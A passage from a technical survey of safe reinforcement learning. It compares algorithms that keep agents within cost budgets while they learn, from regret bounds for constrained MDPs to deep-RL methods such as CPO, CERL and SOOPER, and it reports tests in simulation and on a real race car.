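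In the first episodes, the intervals are so wide that every policy fails the pessimistic test, even the safe ones. The agent therefore has to use a baseline policy whose expected cost is already known to be below the budget. Stradi and colleagues cite a proof that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can stay within its limit from the start and also reduce its regret per episode to zero. This holds even for a simple choice among a few actions.

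In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), the OptPess-LP algorithm follows the baseline policy until its pessimistic estimate of the baseline's cost falls below the midpoint between the baseline's true cost and the budget. With a budget of 10 and a baseline that costs 6, the estimate has to fall below 8. DOPE follows the baseline for a fixed number of episodes, of order S²AH⁴/d², where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the episode length and d the margin between the baseline's cost and the budget. Halving the margin makes this phase four times as long.

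While the agent follows the baseline, it learns only about the states the baseline visits. Because its policies can be random, it can explore further once it knows the baseline's costs well, by departing from the baseline with a probability small enough to keep the added risk within the safety margin. What it observes then narrows its confidence intervals, which allows it to depart more often.

Zheng and Ratliff's algorithm, C-UCRL, returns to the baseline on a fixed schedule. In its kth round, it follows the baseline for h steps and then a newly computed policy for (k − 1)h steps. After 100 rounds with h = 1,000, it has followed the baseline for 100,000 of its 5.05 million steps, or about 2 per cent. Their proof covers an agent that already knows the transition probabilities and has to learn only the rewards and costs, like a rover that knows how it moves but not which places are hazardous.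 The algorithm's regret over T steps is of order T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors.

### Mixing a new policy with the baseline

S-OPS, the safe algorithm of Stradi and colleagues, makes the trade between the baseline and exploration explicit. At the start of each episode it tosses a weighted coin to decide whether to follow the baseline or a new policy, and then keeps to that choice for the whole episode. Let c_b be the baseline's expected cost and w the highest expected cost of the new policy that is consistent with the data. If w exceeds the budget, the agent follows the baseline with probability

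p = (w − ĉ) / (w − c_b).

Suppose the budget is 10, the baseline costs 6 and the new policy could cost as much as 14. Then p = (14 − 10)/(14 − 6) = ½. The expected cost of the mixture is at most ½ × 6 + ½ × 14 = 10, so the agent can try a policy that may be over budget without exceeding the budget on average. If further data lower the worst case to 11, p falls to 1/5. When the worst case reaches 10, the agent no longer needs the baseline.

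The agent can explore from the very first episode. If an episode has 20 steps, the worst possible cost is 20 and p is 10/14, so the agent has a 29 per cent chance of trying something new. With a baseline that costs 9.5 instead of 6, that chance would be only 5 per cent.

S-OPS picks the new policy optimistically, using the lowest plausible costs, so the best permitted policy is always among its candidates. It is pessimistic only in setting p. The proof also allows the rewards to change arbitrarily between episodes, as long as the costs keep the same distribution.

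Under these definitions, a safe algorithm can differ very little from an unsafe one. An agent that alternates between policies costing 14 and 6 violates the budget in every other episode, but one that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin never does, because its expected cost before each toss is 10. Over a hundred episodes, the two agents would cause about the same harm. S-OPS should do better than this in practice, because 14 is only a worst-case figure and the agent revises it after each episode.

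If no baseline is available, the agent has to break the limit for a while to find one. CV-OPS, a companion algorithm in the same paper, runs two learners against each other. One looks for a policy with low violations, and the other picks the constraint currently most violated. The search ends after a number of episodes that does not depend on how long the agent will run afterwards, and the agent then switches to S-OPS. But the bound on the length of this search depends on ρ, the largest safety margin that any policy can achieve (the slack τ in Lee and colleagues' bounds). The bound grows with the fourth power of 1/ρ, so halving ρ makes it 16 times as large.

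### From small violations to none

The table compares the main algorithms. T is now the number of episodes, and the regret column gives the term that dominates in long runs, without constants or logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Needed beforehand | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP (2020) | some policy within budget exists | H²S√(AT) | hard violation of the same order |
| OptPess-LP (2021) | baseline with margin d | H³S√(SAT)/d | none |
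| DOPE (2021) | baseline with margin d | H³S√(AT)/d | none |
| DOPE+ (2024) | baseline with margin d | H²·⁵S√(AT)/d | none |
| S-OPS (2024) | baseline with margin d | H³S√(AT)/d | none |
| MA-OPS (2026) | baseline with margin d | H³S√(AT)/ρ | none |

With OptPess-LP, an agent with unknown transitions can avoid all violations and still keep its regret to the order of √T. But when Bura and colleagues implemented it, the algorithm was so pessimistic that it stayed with its baseline for very long stretches.

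OptPess-LP plans with a single estimated model and gets its optimism from the reward bonus. DOPE keeps the bonus and adds a second source of optimism by letting the agent plan with whichever plausible transition probabilities give the most reward. It still inflates costs to keep the agent within the budget. The change lowers the regret bound by a factor of √S, which is about 4.6 for 21 states.

Bura and colleagues compared the algorithms on a streaming device like the one in Kalagarla and colleagues' test, with the same limit on the fast connection but a buffer of 20 packets. The baseline used only a fifth of what the limit allowed. OptCMDP had the lowest regret but far exceeded the limit, while DOPE and OptPess-LP never exceeded it. DOPE's regret began to level off after an initial phase of following the baseline, but OptPess-LP had not yet explored enough for its regret to do the same.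 How soon DOPE moves beyond its baseline is less clear, because it relied on its baseline for a very long time in Kalagarla and colleagues' later test.

The regret bound gets worse as the baseline's cost approaches the budget, but in the experiments, baselines with costs closer to the budget led to slightly lower regret. This is probably because each baseline was the best policy for some smaller budget, so one with a higher cost also earned more reward while the agent was using it. The bound does not include the baseline's reward and allows for the possibility that an episode spent on the baseline earns nothing.

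DOPE+ tightens the allowance for transition errors. DOPE assumes that an error at any step could change the cost of the remaining episode by as much as H, but the errors cannot all have this large an effect because the whole episode costs at most H. Yu and colleagues use a formula for the total variance over an episode to replace a factor of 2H in the allowance with 8√H, which improves the regret bound by a factor of √H. They also repaired a minor flaw in DOPE's proof, which requires that the allowance never grow as data accumulate, although under the original formula it can.

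If the baseline's margin is a fixed share of H, the regret of DOPE+ is of order H¹·⁵S√(AT). No algorithm can do better than H¹·⁵√(SAT), even without a budget, so the remaining gap is a factor of √S. This improvement applies to very long runs. The new factor 8√H is smaller than 2H only when an episode has more than 16 steps, and the full formula also contains a term of 10⁴H²S² times a squared logarithm, divided by the number of visits. With ten steps and 21 states, this term alone would add more than 1 to the cost of an action until the agent had taken it more than a hundred billion times. Anyone who wanted to use the method would have to reduce the allowance and give up the proof, as Kalagarla and colleagues did with theirs.

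### The price of a small safety margin

OptCMDP's regret bound does not depend on any safety margin, whereas every algorithm without violations has a margin in the denominator of its bound. Stradi and colleagues prove that this dependence is unavoidable. Any algorithm whose hard violation grows more slowly than √T must have regret of order √T/ρ in some environments, where ρ is the margin.

Their bound left a gap because the regret of S-OPS depended on the baseline's own margin d, which may be much smaller than ρ. A baseline that costs 9.5 on a budget of 10 has a margin of 0.5, even if some undiscovered policy costs only 2 and has a margin of 8. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, close the gap with MA-OPS, an algorithm that searches for a baseline with a larger margin before it searches for reward.

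In this search, the agent picks the policy that could plausibly have the largest margin and calculates an optimistic and a pessimistic value for that margin. It tries the policy using the mixing rule of S-OPS, so it stays within budget throughout. If the optimistic value is 9 and the pessimistic value is −3, the policy could cost as much as 13, so the agent follows its old baseline with probability 3/3.5, or 86 per cent. The search ends when the pessimistic value is at least half the optimistic one, for example when they are 4.4 and 8.6. S-OPS then runs with this policy as its new baseline, which has a margin of at least ρ/2.

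If one considers only T and the two margins, the regret of MA-OPS is of order

√T/ρ + 1/(dρ).

Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that avoids violations can do better by more than logarithmic factors. Each term corresponds to a different difficulty, which is visible in problems with a single choice per episode.

The first term comes from actions whose average cost is at or just above the budget. Suppose a rewarding action's average cost either equals the budget or exceeds it by about 1/√T. The agent cannot reliably distinguish these cases in T episodes, so to be safe in both it must sometimes take a less rewarding action that is under budget by ρ. With a million episodes and ρ = 0.1, the possible excess is 0.001, so the agent must take the safer action about 1 per cent of the time. If that action earns 1 unit less, the total loss is about 10,000 units, which is √T/ρ. This loss is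 unnecessary if the rewarding action was within budget all along.

The second term comes from leaving the baseline. Suppose two untried actions both look rewarding. One is under budget by ρ and the other exceeds the budget by more than ρ, but the agent does not know which is which. The baseline is under budget by only d, so the agent can try the two actions in only about d/ρ of its episodes. Because the costs are noisy, it needs about 1/ρ² tries to tell the actions apart. The search therefore takes about (1/ρ²) ÷ (d/ρ) = 1/(dρ) episodes, and the agent follows the baseline in most of them. With d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the agent needs about a hundred tries and can make one every ten episodes, so the search takes about a thousand episodes.

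The next table gives the regret for a million episodes and ρ = 0.1, again without constants. The middle column uses the S-OPS bound, which Zuo and Stradi improved to √T/d with a better proof.

| Baseline's margin d | S-OPS: √T/d | MA-OPS: √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 10,100 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 11,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000,000 | 110,000 |

If each episode can lose at most 1 unit of reward, the total loss cannot exceed 1,000,000, so the bound for S-OPS is uninformative in the last two rows. With MA-OPS, an agent with a barely safe baseline explores very slowly until it finds a policy with a larger margin, after which the baseline's margin no longer matters. But if d were a millionth, finding such a policy would take around ten million episodes, so the agent would stay close to its baseline for all 1,000,000 episodes. With a margin of zero, it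 could never take any risk.

This gives an engineer who can choose the baseline a reason to prefer an unproductive policy with a wide margin over a productive one close to the limit. Stradi and colleagues think such a policy is often available, because many systems can simply do nothing. A parked rover, for example, has nearly the largest margin possible. But if even the safest policy is close to the limit, ρ is small and a better baseline doesn't help.

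### How many episodes a good policy takes

Regret adds up losses over all of learning. A designer who can tolerate violations during training may only want to know how many episodes the agent needs to learn a good policy. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, answer this for two versions of the first promise. Under *relaxed feasibility*, the final policy may fall short of the best reward by up to ε and exceed the budget by up to ε. *Strict feasibility* allows the same shortfall in reward but does not let the policy exceed the budget. Both results hold with high probability.

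The relaxed version takes about SAH³/ε² episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. An agent with no budget needs at least this many, so a budget that allows a small overshoot adds essentially no episodes. The strict version takes about SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²) episodes, which is (H/ρ)² times as many. For the rover's grid with ten-step episodes and ε = 0.1, the relaxed version takes about 6 million episodes. If the largest available margin is 2, the strict version takes 25 times as many, or 150 million.

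The extra factor comes from the margin the agent needs to be sure of meeting the budget. It has to aim below the budget by at least as much as its estimates might be wrong. Each unit by which it tightens the budget can reduce the reward by up to H/ρ, by the same reasoning as for the limit on the Lagrange multiplier. If the agent may lose only ε in reward, it can tighten the budget by only ερ/H, so its estimates must be accurate to within ερ/H. Since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, making it H/ρ times smaller takes (H/ρ)² times as many episodes.

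The algorithm adjusts a Lagrange multiplier inside its estimated model and, like UCRL2, updates that model only when some visit count has doubled. The strict result matches a lower bound for a similar problem in which the agent can query a simulator about any state and action. By this measure, an agent that has to travel to a state to learn about it does no worse than one with a simulator.

"Strict" describes only the final policy. While it learns, the agent underestimates costs in order to explore, so some of the earlier policies may exceed the budget. A rover could exceed its budget in several episodes before learning a safe policy, and it might not survive them.

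### What the guarantees require

The environment must have a small, finite number of states. The regret bounds and the computation both grow with the number of states, S. Before every episode, OptCMDP solves a linear program with about S²AH variables, or 40 million for 1,000 states, four actions and ten steps. Bura and colleagues left larger problems for future work.

*Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, by Yu, Wei and Lee (2026), handles very large state spaces by assuming that transitions, rewards and costs are linear functions of a known list of features. The algorithm's computing time does not depend on the number of states, and both its regret and its hard violation grow with √T, even if no policy has any safety margin. Rewards and costs may also change from episode to episode, as long as the agent sees them in full afterwards. But the hard violation is not zero, so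 the agent may exceed the budget in some episodes. The method also depends on someone finding suitable features first.

The algorithms without violations also rely on prior information about the baseline. Suppose an engineer believes that the baseline costs 6 when it actually costs 8. A half-and-half mixture with a policy that costs 14 then has an expected cost of 11, and the agent exceeds its budget of 10 without detecting the violation. Zuo and Stradi need only an upper limit on the baseline's cost, which is easier to provide than an exact figure. A cautious engineer could state 8 for a baseline that probably costs 6, but the agent would then explore more slowly.

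Each episode must also start with a reset. Without resets, the agent cannot choose between two policies at random and start again from the same state. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* gives an efficient algorithm for this setting, with regret and violation both of order √T over T steps. The violation is the soft kind, so later steps under the budget can offset earlier steps over it. The algorithm also assumes that the agent can always return to the states that matter in the long run, which excludes environments with traps.

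Finally, the limit still applies to expected cost, so a policy can be within the budget in every episode while the agent following it exceeds the budget in some of them. If the rover at the edge of the dark ground has a budget of 5, a detour with zero cost and a worst-case cost of 50 for getting stuck, S-OPS would let it drive across with probability 5/50, or 10 per cent, on each delivery, which keeps every policy within the budget. After ten deliveries, there is a 65 per cent chance that the rover has tried to cross, in which case it has sunk if the ground is soft. The proof assumes that the rover begins the next episode back at the lander, even if it sank in the previous one.

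## Cost constraints in deep reinforcement learning and on robots

The algorithms that keep every episode within budget count how often the agent has taken each action in each state. A robot with a camera almost never sees the same image twice, so nearly all its counts would be zero or one. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the counts with neural networks. One network, the policy, turns an observation into probabilities for the actions. Others, called critics, estimate how much reward and cost will follow an action. A network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so experience in one state also changes the estimates for states the robot has never visited.

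These estimates have no proven error limits. An agent measures the cost of its policy by running it, and a few episodes give only a rough figure. If the cost per episode has a standard deviation of 40, an average over ten episodes is typically off by about 13, which is half of a budget of 25. Confidence intervals also become approximate, so engineers usually substitute an ensemble of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The networks' predictions tend to be similar where data is plentiful and to differ elsewhere, so the agent uses their spread as a measure of its uncertainty. But all the networks can make the same mistake, so the spread can be small even when the prediction is wrong.

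### Raising the penalty after overspending

The most common method adjusts the Lagrange multiplier λ during training. After each batch of episodes, the agent compares its measured cost C with the budget ĉ and updates

λ ← max{0, λ + α(C − ĉ)},

where α is a step size. Between updates, the policy network trains on reward minus λ times cost. Safe RLHF adjusts its penalty on harmful answers in much the same way.

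The rover with a wear budget of 5 shows why this method exceeds the budget early in training. With λ at zero, the rover always drives fast, at a cost of 10. If α is 0.1, each update adds 0.5 to λ, so λ takes 16 updates to reach its correct value of 8, by which time the rover is 80 units over budget in total. In general, an agent that starts with λ at zero must exceed its budget by a total of at least the correct λ divided by α. A larger step size shortens this phase but makes the agent unstable. With α at 1, λ rises from 0 to 5 to 10 and then alternates between 5 and 10, so the rover switches between always driving fast and always driving slowly. A high starting λ avoids the early excess, but λ then falls for as long as the agent is under budget.

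In practice the step sizes are often small. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, started one multiplier at 0.001 with a step size of 0.005. Under the rule above, the agent would have to exceed the cost limit by a total of about 200 units before λ reached 1.

*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) tested a widely used version called SAC-Lagrangian. It adjusts two weights while it learns, one on cost and one on the policy's randomness, which keeps the agent exploring. In three simulated navigation tasks, SAC-Lagrangian broke the cost limit early in training. In the hardest task, which placed eight hazards at random in every episode, it never learned to stay within the limit. Pretraining the agent on a version of the task without goals did not solve the problem, because the policy changed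 again once the agent began learning from the real reward.

### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam, Held and colleagues introduced constrained policy optimisation (CPO) in 2017 to keep each new policy within the budget, rather than react to overspending afterwards. At every update, CPO searches for the policy with the largest estimated gain in reward among those that stay close to the old policy and have an estimated cost of at most ĉ. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and keeps the average divergence below a small number δ.

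The closeness condition is necessary because all the data come from the old policy, so the estimates are reliable only for similar policies. Even then they contain errors. If the estimates are exact for the old policy, the new policy's discounted cost can still be as high as

ĉ + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest average change in expected remaining cost, over all states, that one action from the new policy causes. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the settings that Eckel and colleagues used, the second term is 1,400ε. An ε of just 0.01 therefore allows the agent to exceed its budget by 14. Errors from sampling add to this. A network with random starting weights may also be over budget from the beginning, in which case CPO first takes steps that only lower the cost.

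In tests reported in *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024), CPO took about 1.5 million steps, or 1,500 episodes, to get within its cost limit. A physical robot would be learning with an unsafe policy throughout those episodes.

### Safety Gym and what it measured

In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without touching hazards or fragile objects. They argued for constraints because the right fixed penalty is hard to find, and Ramirez and colleagues later made the same argument.

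In their experiments, algorithms without a constraint earned the most reward and incurred the most cost. Those with an adjustable multiplier ended close to the cost limit but earned much less reward. CPO often finished over the limit, which the researchers attributed to errors in its approximations.

Eckel and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a successor, Safety-Gymnasium. The table gives their results, averaged over three training runs, for a robot that must reach goals with a cost limit of 25 per episode. TRPO-Lag and SAC-Lag use multipliers. SAC-LB uses a penalty that rises as the agent nears the limit, and WCSAC limits the average cost of the worst half of episodes. The cost rate is the total cost during training divided by the number of steps.

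| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost | Final cost, worst half of episodes | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lag | −1.57 | 27.07 | 49.00 | 0.05 |
| CPO | −0.36 | 42.60 | 85.20 | 0.01 |
| SAC-Lag | 25.73 | 57.07 | 83.00 | 0.06 |
| SAC-LB | 26.41 | 64.60 | 96.93 | 0.06 |
| WCSAC | −5.09 | 42.03 | 73.13 | 0.16 |

All five finished over the limit. The two that learned to reach the goals incurred more than twice the allowed cost, and the other three achieved almost nothing. CPO had the lowest cost rate, but its final policies were far from safe. Their cost in the worst half of test episodes was exactly twice the overall average, so the other half incurred no cost. These figures are rough because each run had only ten test episodes.

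### How a low cost rate can hide long violations

Two agents can have the same cost rate and still behave very differently. Suppose each incurs ten units of cost in a 50-step episode, one for each step in contact with a forbidden zone. One agent briefly touches the edge of the zone ten times, while the other drives in and stays for ten steps. Eckel and colleagues argue that the second agent is more dangerous. It also learns less about where the boundary lies.

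Eckel and colleagues propose a measure called *expected maximum consecutive cost steps*, or EMCC. For each episode, it divides the longest unbroken run of costly steps by the episode's length. Training proceeds in batches of one or more episodes, and EMCC is the average of each batch's highest value over many batches. They calculate it separately for each third of training and use only the worst tenth of the batches.

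In one of their tasks, an agent tries to get as close as possible to the centre of a circle without entering a costly zone around it. CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, however, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, which correspond to runs of about 10 and 25 costly steps in a 50-step episode. WCSAC's final policy had a cost of 0.01, while CPO's had a cost of 8.28, above the limit of 5. Someone who tested only the final policies would therefore have chosen WCSAC and missed its longer runs of costly steps during training.

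Dividing the cost by the episode's length also helps expose agents whose costs look low only because their episodes end early. In a task where a one-legged robot hops forward, TRPO-Lag had a lower cost per episode than SAC-LB early in training, largely because its episodes were much shorter. However, TRPO-Lag's EMCC was higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.76 for SAC-LB.

EMCC also has weaknesses. TRPO-Lag got one of the lowest EMCC scores in the circle task, 0.19, by driving straight through the costly zone. The crossing took only nine steps, but the limit was 5, so TRPO-Lag broke it every time. The comparison between algorithms is also uneven, because TRPO-Lag and CPO collected ten or twenty episodes per batch and the other three only one, and the worst of ten episodes will usually look worse than a single one. Most importantly for an agent that could destroy itself, EMCC does not measure how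 severe each violation is. A fatal crash that ends the episode may add only one costly step. Operators therefore also need to know the number and size of the violations.

### Raising the penalty before the limit

A log barrier makes cost more expensive before the agent reaches its limit. The agent maximises

V(π) + η log(ĉ − C(π)),

where η sets the strength of the barrier. Near the limit the logarithm falls towards minus infinity. The effective price of another unit of cost is η/(ĉ − C(π)), so with η = 1 it is 0.2 at a safety margin of 5 and 10 at a margin of 0.1. A multiplier, by contrast, rises only after the agent has gone over budget.

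CERL (As et al., 2024) combines a log barrier with an ensemble of learned models that predict what will happen from camera images. The agent calculates its margin below the cost limit from the model that predicts the highest cost. It also takes smaller learning steps near the limit, so that a single update is less likely to push the cost over the limit.

On three Safety Gym tasks with extra obstacles and a cost limit of 25, CERL was the only method tested whose measured cost stayed within the limit throughout training. LAMBDA, an earlier method that also learns a model from images but uses a form of multiplier, took about as long as CPO to get within the limit. This suggests that a good model is not enough without cautious policy updates, although CERL's uncertainty estimates were also better. By the end of training, LAMBDA earned slightly more reward than CERL in one task.

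The barrier works only if it is strict. SAC-LB smooths its barrier so that the penalty stays finite beyond the limit, and it had the highest final cost in the table above. In theory, CERL's optimiser keeps its policies within the limit, provided the first policy is safe, the costs vary smoothly and the estimates are unbiased. As and colleagues concede that nobody can realistically ensure these conditions for large neural networks.

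### Handing control to a safer policy

An agent can also try out a new policy with a safer one as backup. Yang and colleagues first train a "guide" policy in a controlled environment that gives costs but no task reward. On the real task, a second policy, the "student", acts until it incurs a cost, and then the guide controls the robot for the rest of the episode. The student also gets a bonus for imitating the guide, and this bonus shrinks as the student becomes safer. In ten runs on each of three tasks, this method stayed within the cost limit throughout training. The only other method to do so began with an expert already trained on the task.

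Waiting for the first cost is reasonable if the budget allows a few minor violations, but not if the first cost is the loss of the robot.

### SOOPER

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, which starts with a cautious baseline policy and hands control to it before the expected damage exceeds the budget. The baseline can come from a simulator or from recorded data. For most of their simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained it under randomly varied physics, such as different pole lengths, and added to the training cost wherever these variations led to different next states.

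While the agent acts, an ensemble of networks learns to predict the next state. The agent uses this model to estimate what it would cost to take a proposed action a in state s and then follow the baseline for the rest of the episode:

Q(s, a) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( C(sₜ, aₜ) + κ u(sₜ, aₜ) ) ].

Here u is the spread of the ensemble's predictions and κ is the weight of the uncertainty penalty. The penalty replaces a search for the worst plausible environment, which would take far too much computation. If κ is large enough, Q is at least as high as the cost in that environment.

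At step t, the new policy may take its proposed action only if

(discounted cost so far) + γᵗ Q(s, a) < ĉ.

Otherwise the baseline chooses the action. Suppose the budget is 5, γ is 0.9 and the rover has used 3 units by step 10, when a unit of future cost counts for 0.35. If Q is 4, the total is 4.4, so the rover may go ahead. If the ensemble is less certain and Q is 7, the total is 5.4, so the baseline takes over. The test is equivalent to checking that Q is less than the remaining budget used in Kim and colleagues' planner. S-OPS chooses between its two policies before an episode begins, whereas SOOPER can switch mid-episode.

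The agent improves its new policy in imagined episodes generated with the learned model. An imagined episode ends as soon as an action would fail the test, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the baseline would earn from that point. Suppose the baseline would earn 20, a shortcut that fails the test would earn 50, and a longer route that passes it would earn 30. The shortcut counts as 20, so the agent learns to take the longer route. Because the test is part of the imagined environment, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy without a multiplier.

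The agent also earns a bonus for visiting places where the ensemble disagrees. Part of the bonus is for finding more reward, and part is for making more actions permissible. As the agent collects data, the uncertainty penalty shrinks, Q falls and more actions pass the test. This lets SOOPER enlarge its set of safe policies while it learns the task.

When Wendl and colleagues let the imagined episodes continue after a failed test, costs in two tasks stayed high. The agent could not learn that its plans would trigger a handover, so it kept making plans it could not carry out.

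### What SOOPER assumes

The safety theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. It assumes that the environment adds only well-behaved random noise to each movement and that the model's uncertainty estimates are correct. It also assumes that the environment's dynamics are smooth, with known limits on how complex they are and how fast they change. Engineers cannot check whether neural networks meet these conditions, so the theorem does not strictly cover the version used in the experiments.

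The assumption about the baseline is even more demanding. The baseline must be within budget in every environment that seems plausible at the start. Its expected cost must also be no higher than that of the best permitted policy from every state, including states the baseline would never reach by itself. A rover's baseline could fail this requirement if it is very good at avoiding soft sand but can't get the rover out of it.

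A second theorem shows that the regret per episode shrinks towards zero, but its bound has enormous constants, one of which grows exponentially as the baseline becomes less random. For a robot with two controls that each range from −1 to 1, and a baseline with a standard deviation of 0.5, this constant is at least 3.5 million, and the bound contains its square. The theorem therefore shows that the agent eventually approaches the best reward, but the bound is too loose to be a useful estimate of how soon.

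The uncertainty penalty stops the rover at the edge of the dark ground if the networks in the ensemble make different predictions about what happens there. But if the networks were trained only on data from rock and all predict firm ground, the rover passes the test and may sink.

### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including walking robots, a cart that swings up a pole and a race car. In each task, the physics differed from the physics the baseline had trained on. They ran each method five times and usually measured cost as an average over 128 episodes. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training in all five tasks, and it earned at least as much reward as every other method that stayed within the limit. It also worked on the pole-swinging task when its only input was three small greyscale images, and on a navigation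 task with a baseline trained on 2 million recorded steps.

In another test, Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal the robot had to reach. SOOPER began with a policy trained on the larger goal and learned the new task, while agents that started from scratch did not learn it within 200 episodes. A fallback that just braked also kept the robot within its limit, but the robot learned more slowly than with SOOPER. A good baseline therefore helps an agent find reward as well as avoid harm. The team also disturbed the robots' controls by up to a quarter of their maximum setting, and SOOPER still met its limits.

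The physical test used a fast remote-controlled car that receives 60 commands per second. It had to reach a goal behind three tyres, and the cost of hitting a tyre depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch incurred a lower cost than a crash. The baseline came from a simulator. In five training runs, the car learned to earn roughly twice the baseline's reward, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout. SOOPER also stayed within the limit when the baseline came from 25,000 recorded steps (about ten minutes) of real driving.

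This is good evidence that a real robot can learn within a cost budget, but the conditions were favourable. The car could survive hitting a tyre, each episode began with a reset, and the limit applied only to the expected cost. Wendl and colleagues describe learning without resets as an open problem.

### Other recent methods and what they must know

ActSafe (2025) also learns a model and plans pessimistically about cost. It first explores without regard to reward, then switches to maximizing reward. Wendl and colleagues point out that it can therefore perform poorly while exploring. ActSafe has a safety guarantee, but Vignola and colleagues note that its practical version only approximates the worst-case calculation the guarantee depends on.

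Their method, which checks each policy against every sampled model, found a near-optimal policy in a pendulum task sooner than two versions of ActSafe that explored for the first three or five episodes. For a system with four state variables and an error bound of 2, its safety theorem requires at least 8,900 samples for 95 per cent confidence, but the small simulations used 30. The neural-network version uses five samples and has no guarantee.

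Vignola and colleagues tested this version on the same kind of race car. They first trained the model on 25,000 steps from a safe but mediocre driver, and the agent then learned for 75 episodes in each of three runs. The cost stayed within a limit of 15, which allowed light contact with the tyres. Costs were higher in a version that used only the average of the five cost estimates. Zero violations in 225 episodes would rule out only violation rates above about 1.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

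In *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply limits at every step instead of to the total cost. An engineer writes each requirement as a function of the state that must not rise above zero, such as the minimum allowed distance to a wall minus the actual distance. A safety layer between the policy and the motors uses the robot's equations of motion to calculate how an action would change this function, and alters the action if necessary. In the earlier version of the method, the layer weakened every movement towards or away from a nearby boundary, so a drone close to a wall had trouble leaving it. The new version changes only actions that would bring the robot closer to the boundary.

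The method was tested in simulation on a drone and on robot arms playing air hockey, with 15 runs per experiment. The robots learned faster than with the earlier version, and violations were close to but not exactly zero. Early in training, violations could be higher than with the earlier version because the robots moved more freely. Some small violations arose because the equations left out details of the motors. The constraint functions can also come from data, but the agent then has to collect examples. Magliano and colleagues found that an initial phase without constraints caused many of the violations.

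The table compares the methods by the knowledge they need and by their record during training.

| Method | Needed in advance | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|
| Multipliers and CPO | a cost signal and a budget | common at first, and in some tasks permanent |
| CERL (2024) | for its guarantee, a safe first policy and smooth costs | none in measured averages on three simulated tasks |
| ActSafe (2025) | a model with reliable error limits and some safe policies | none, with high probability, if its assumptions hold |
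| SOOPER (January 2026) | a baseline that is safe in every plausible environment | none in measured averages on five simulated tasks and a real car |
| Sampling-based (May 2026) | a limit on the model's error and a policy that is safe within it | none in the main simulations or in the car's average cost |
| Directional constraints (July 2026) | equations of motion and constraint functions, or data to learn the constraints | close to zero per episode, sometimes higher early on |

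The methods with the fewest violations need the most prior knowledge. Multiplier methods need almost none, because they learn where the limit is by exceeding it. The entries in the last column are also not directly comparable, because directional constraints count violations at every step, while SOOPER's results average the cost over many episodes. If a robot briefly exceeded its limit in one episode out of a hundred, the first measure would record a violation, but the second might not.
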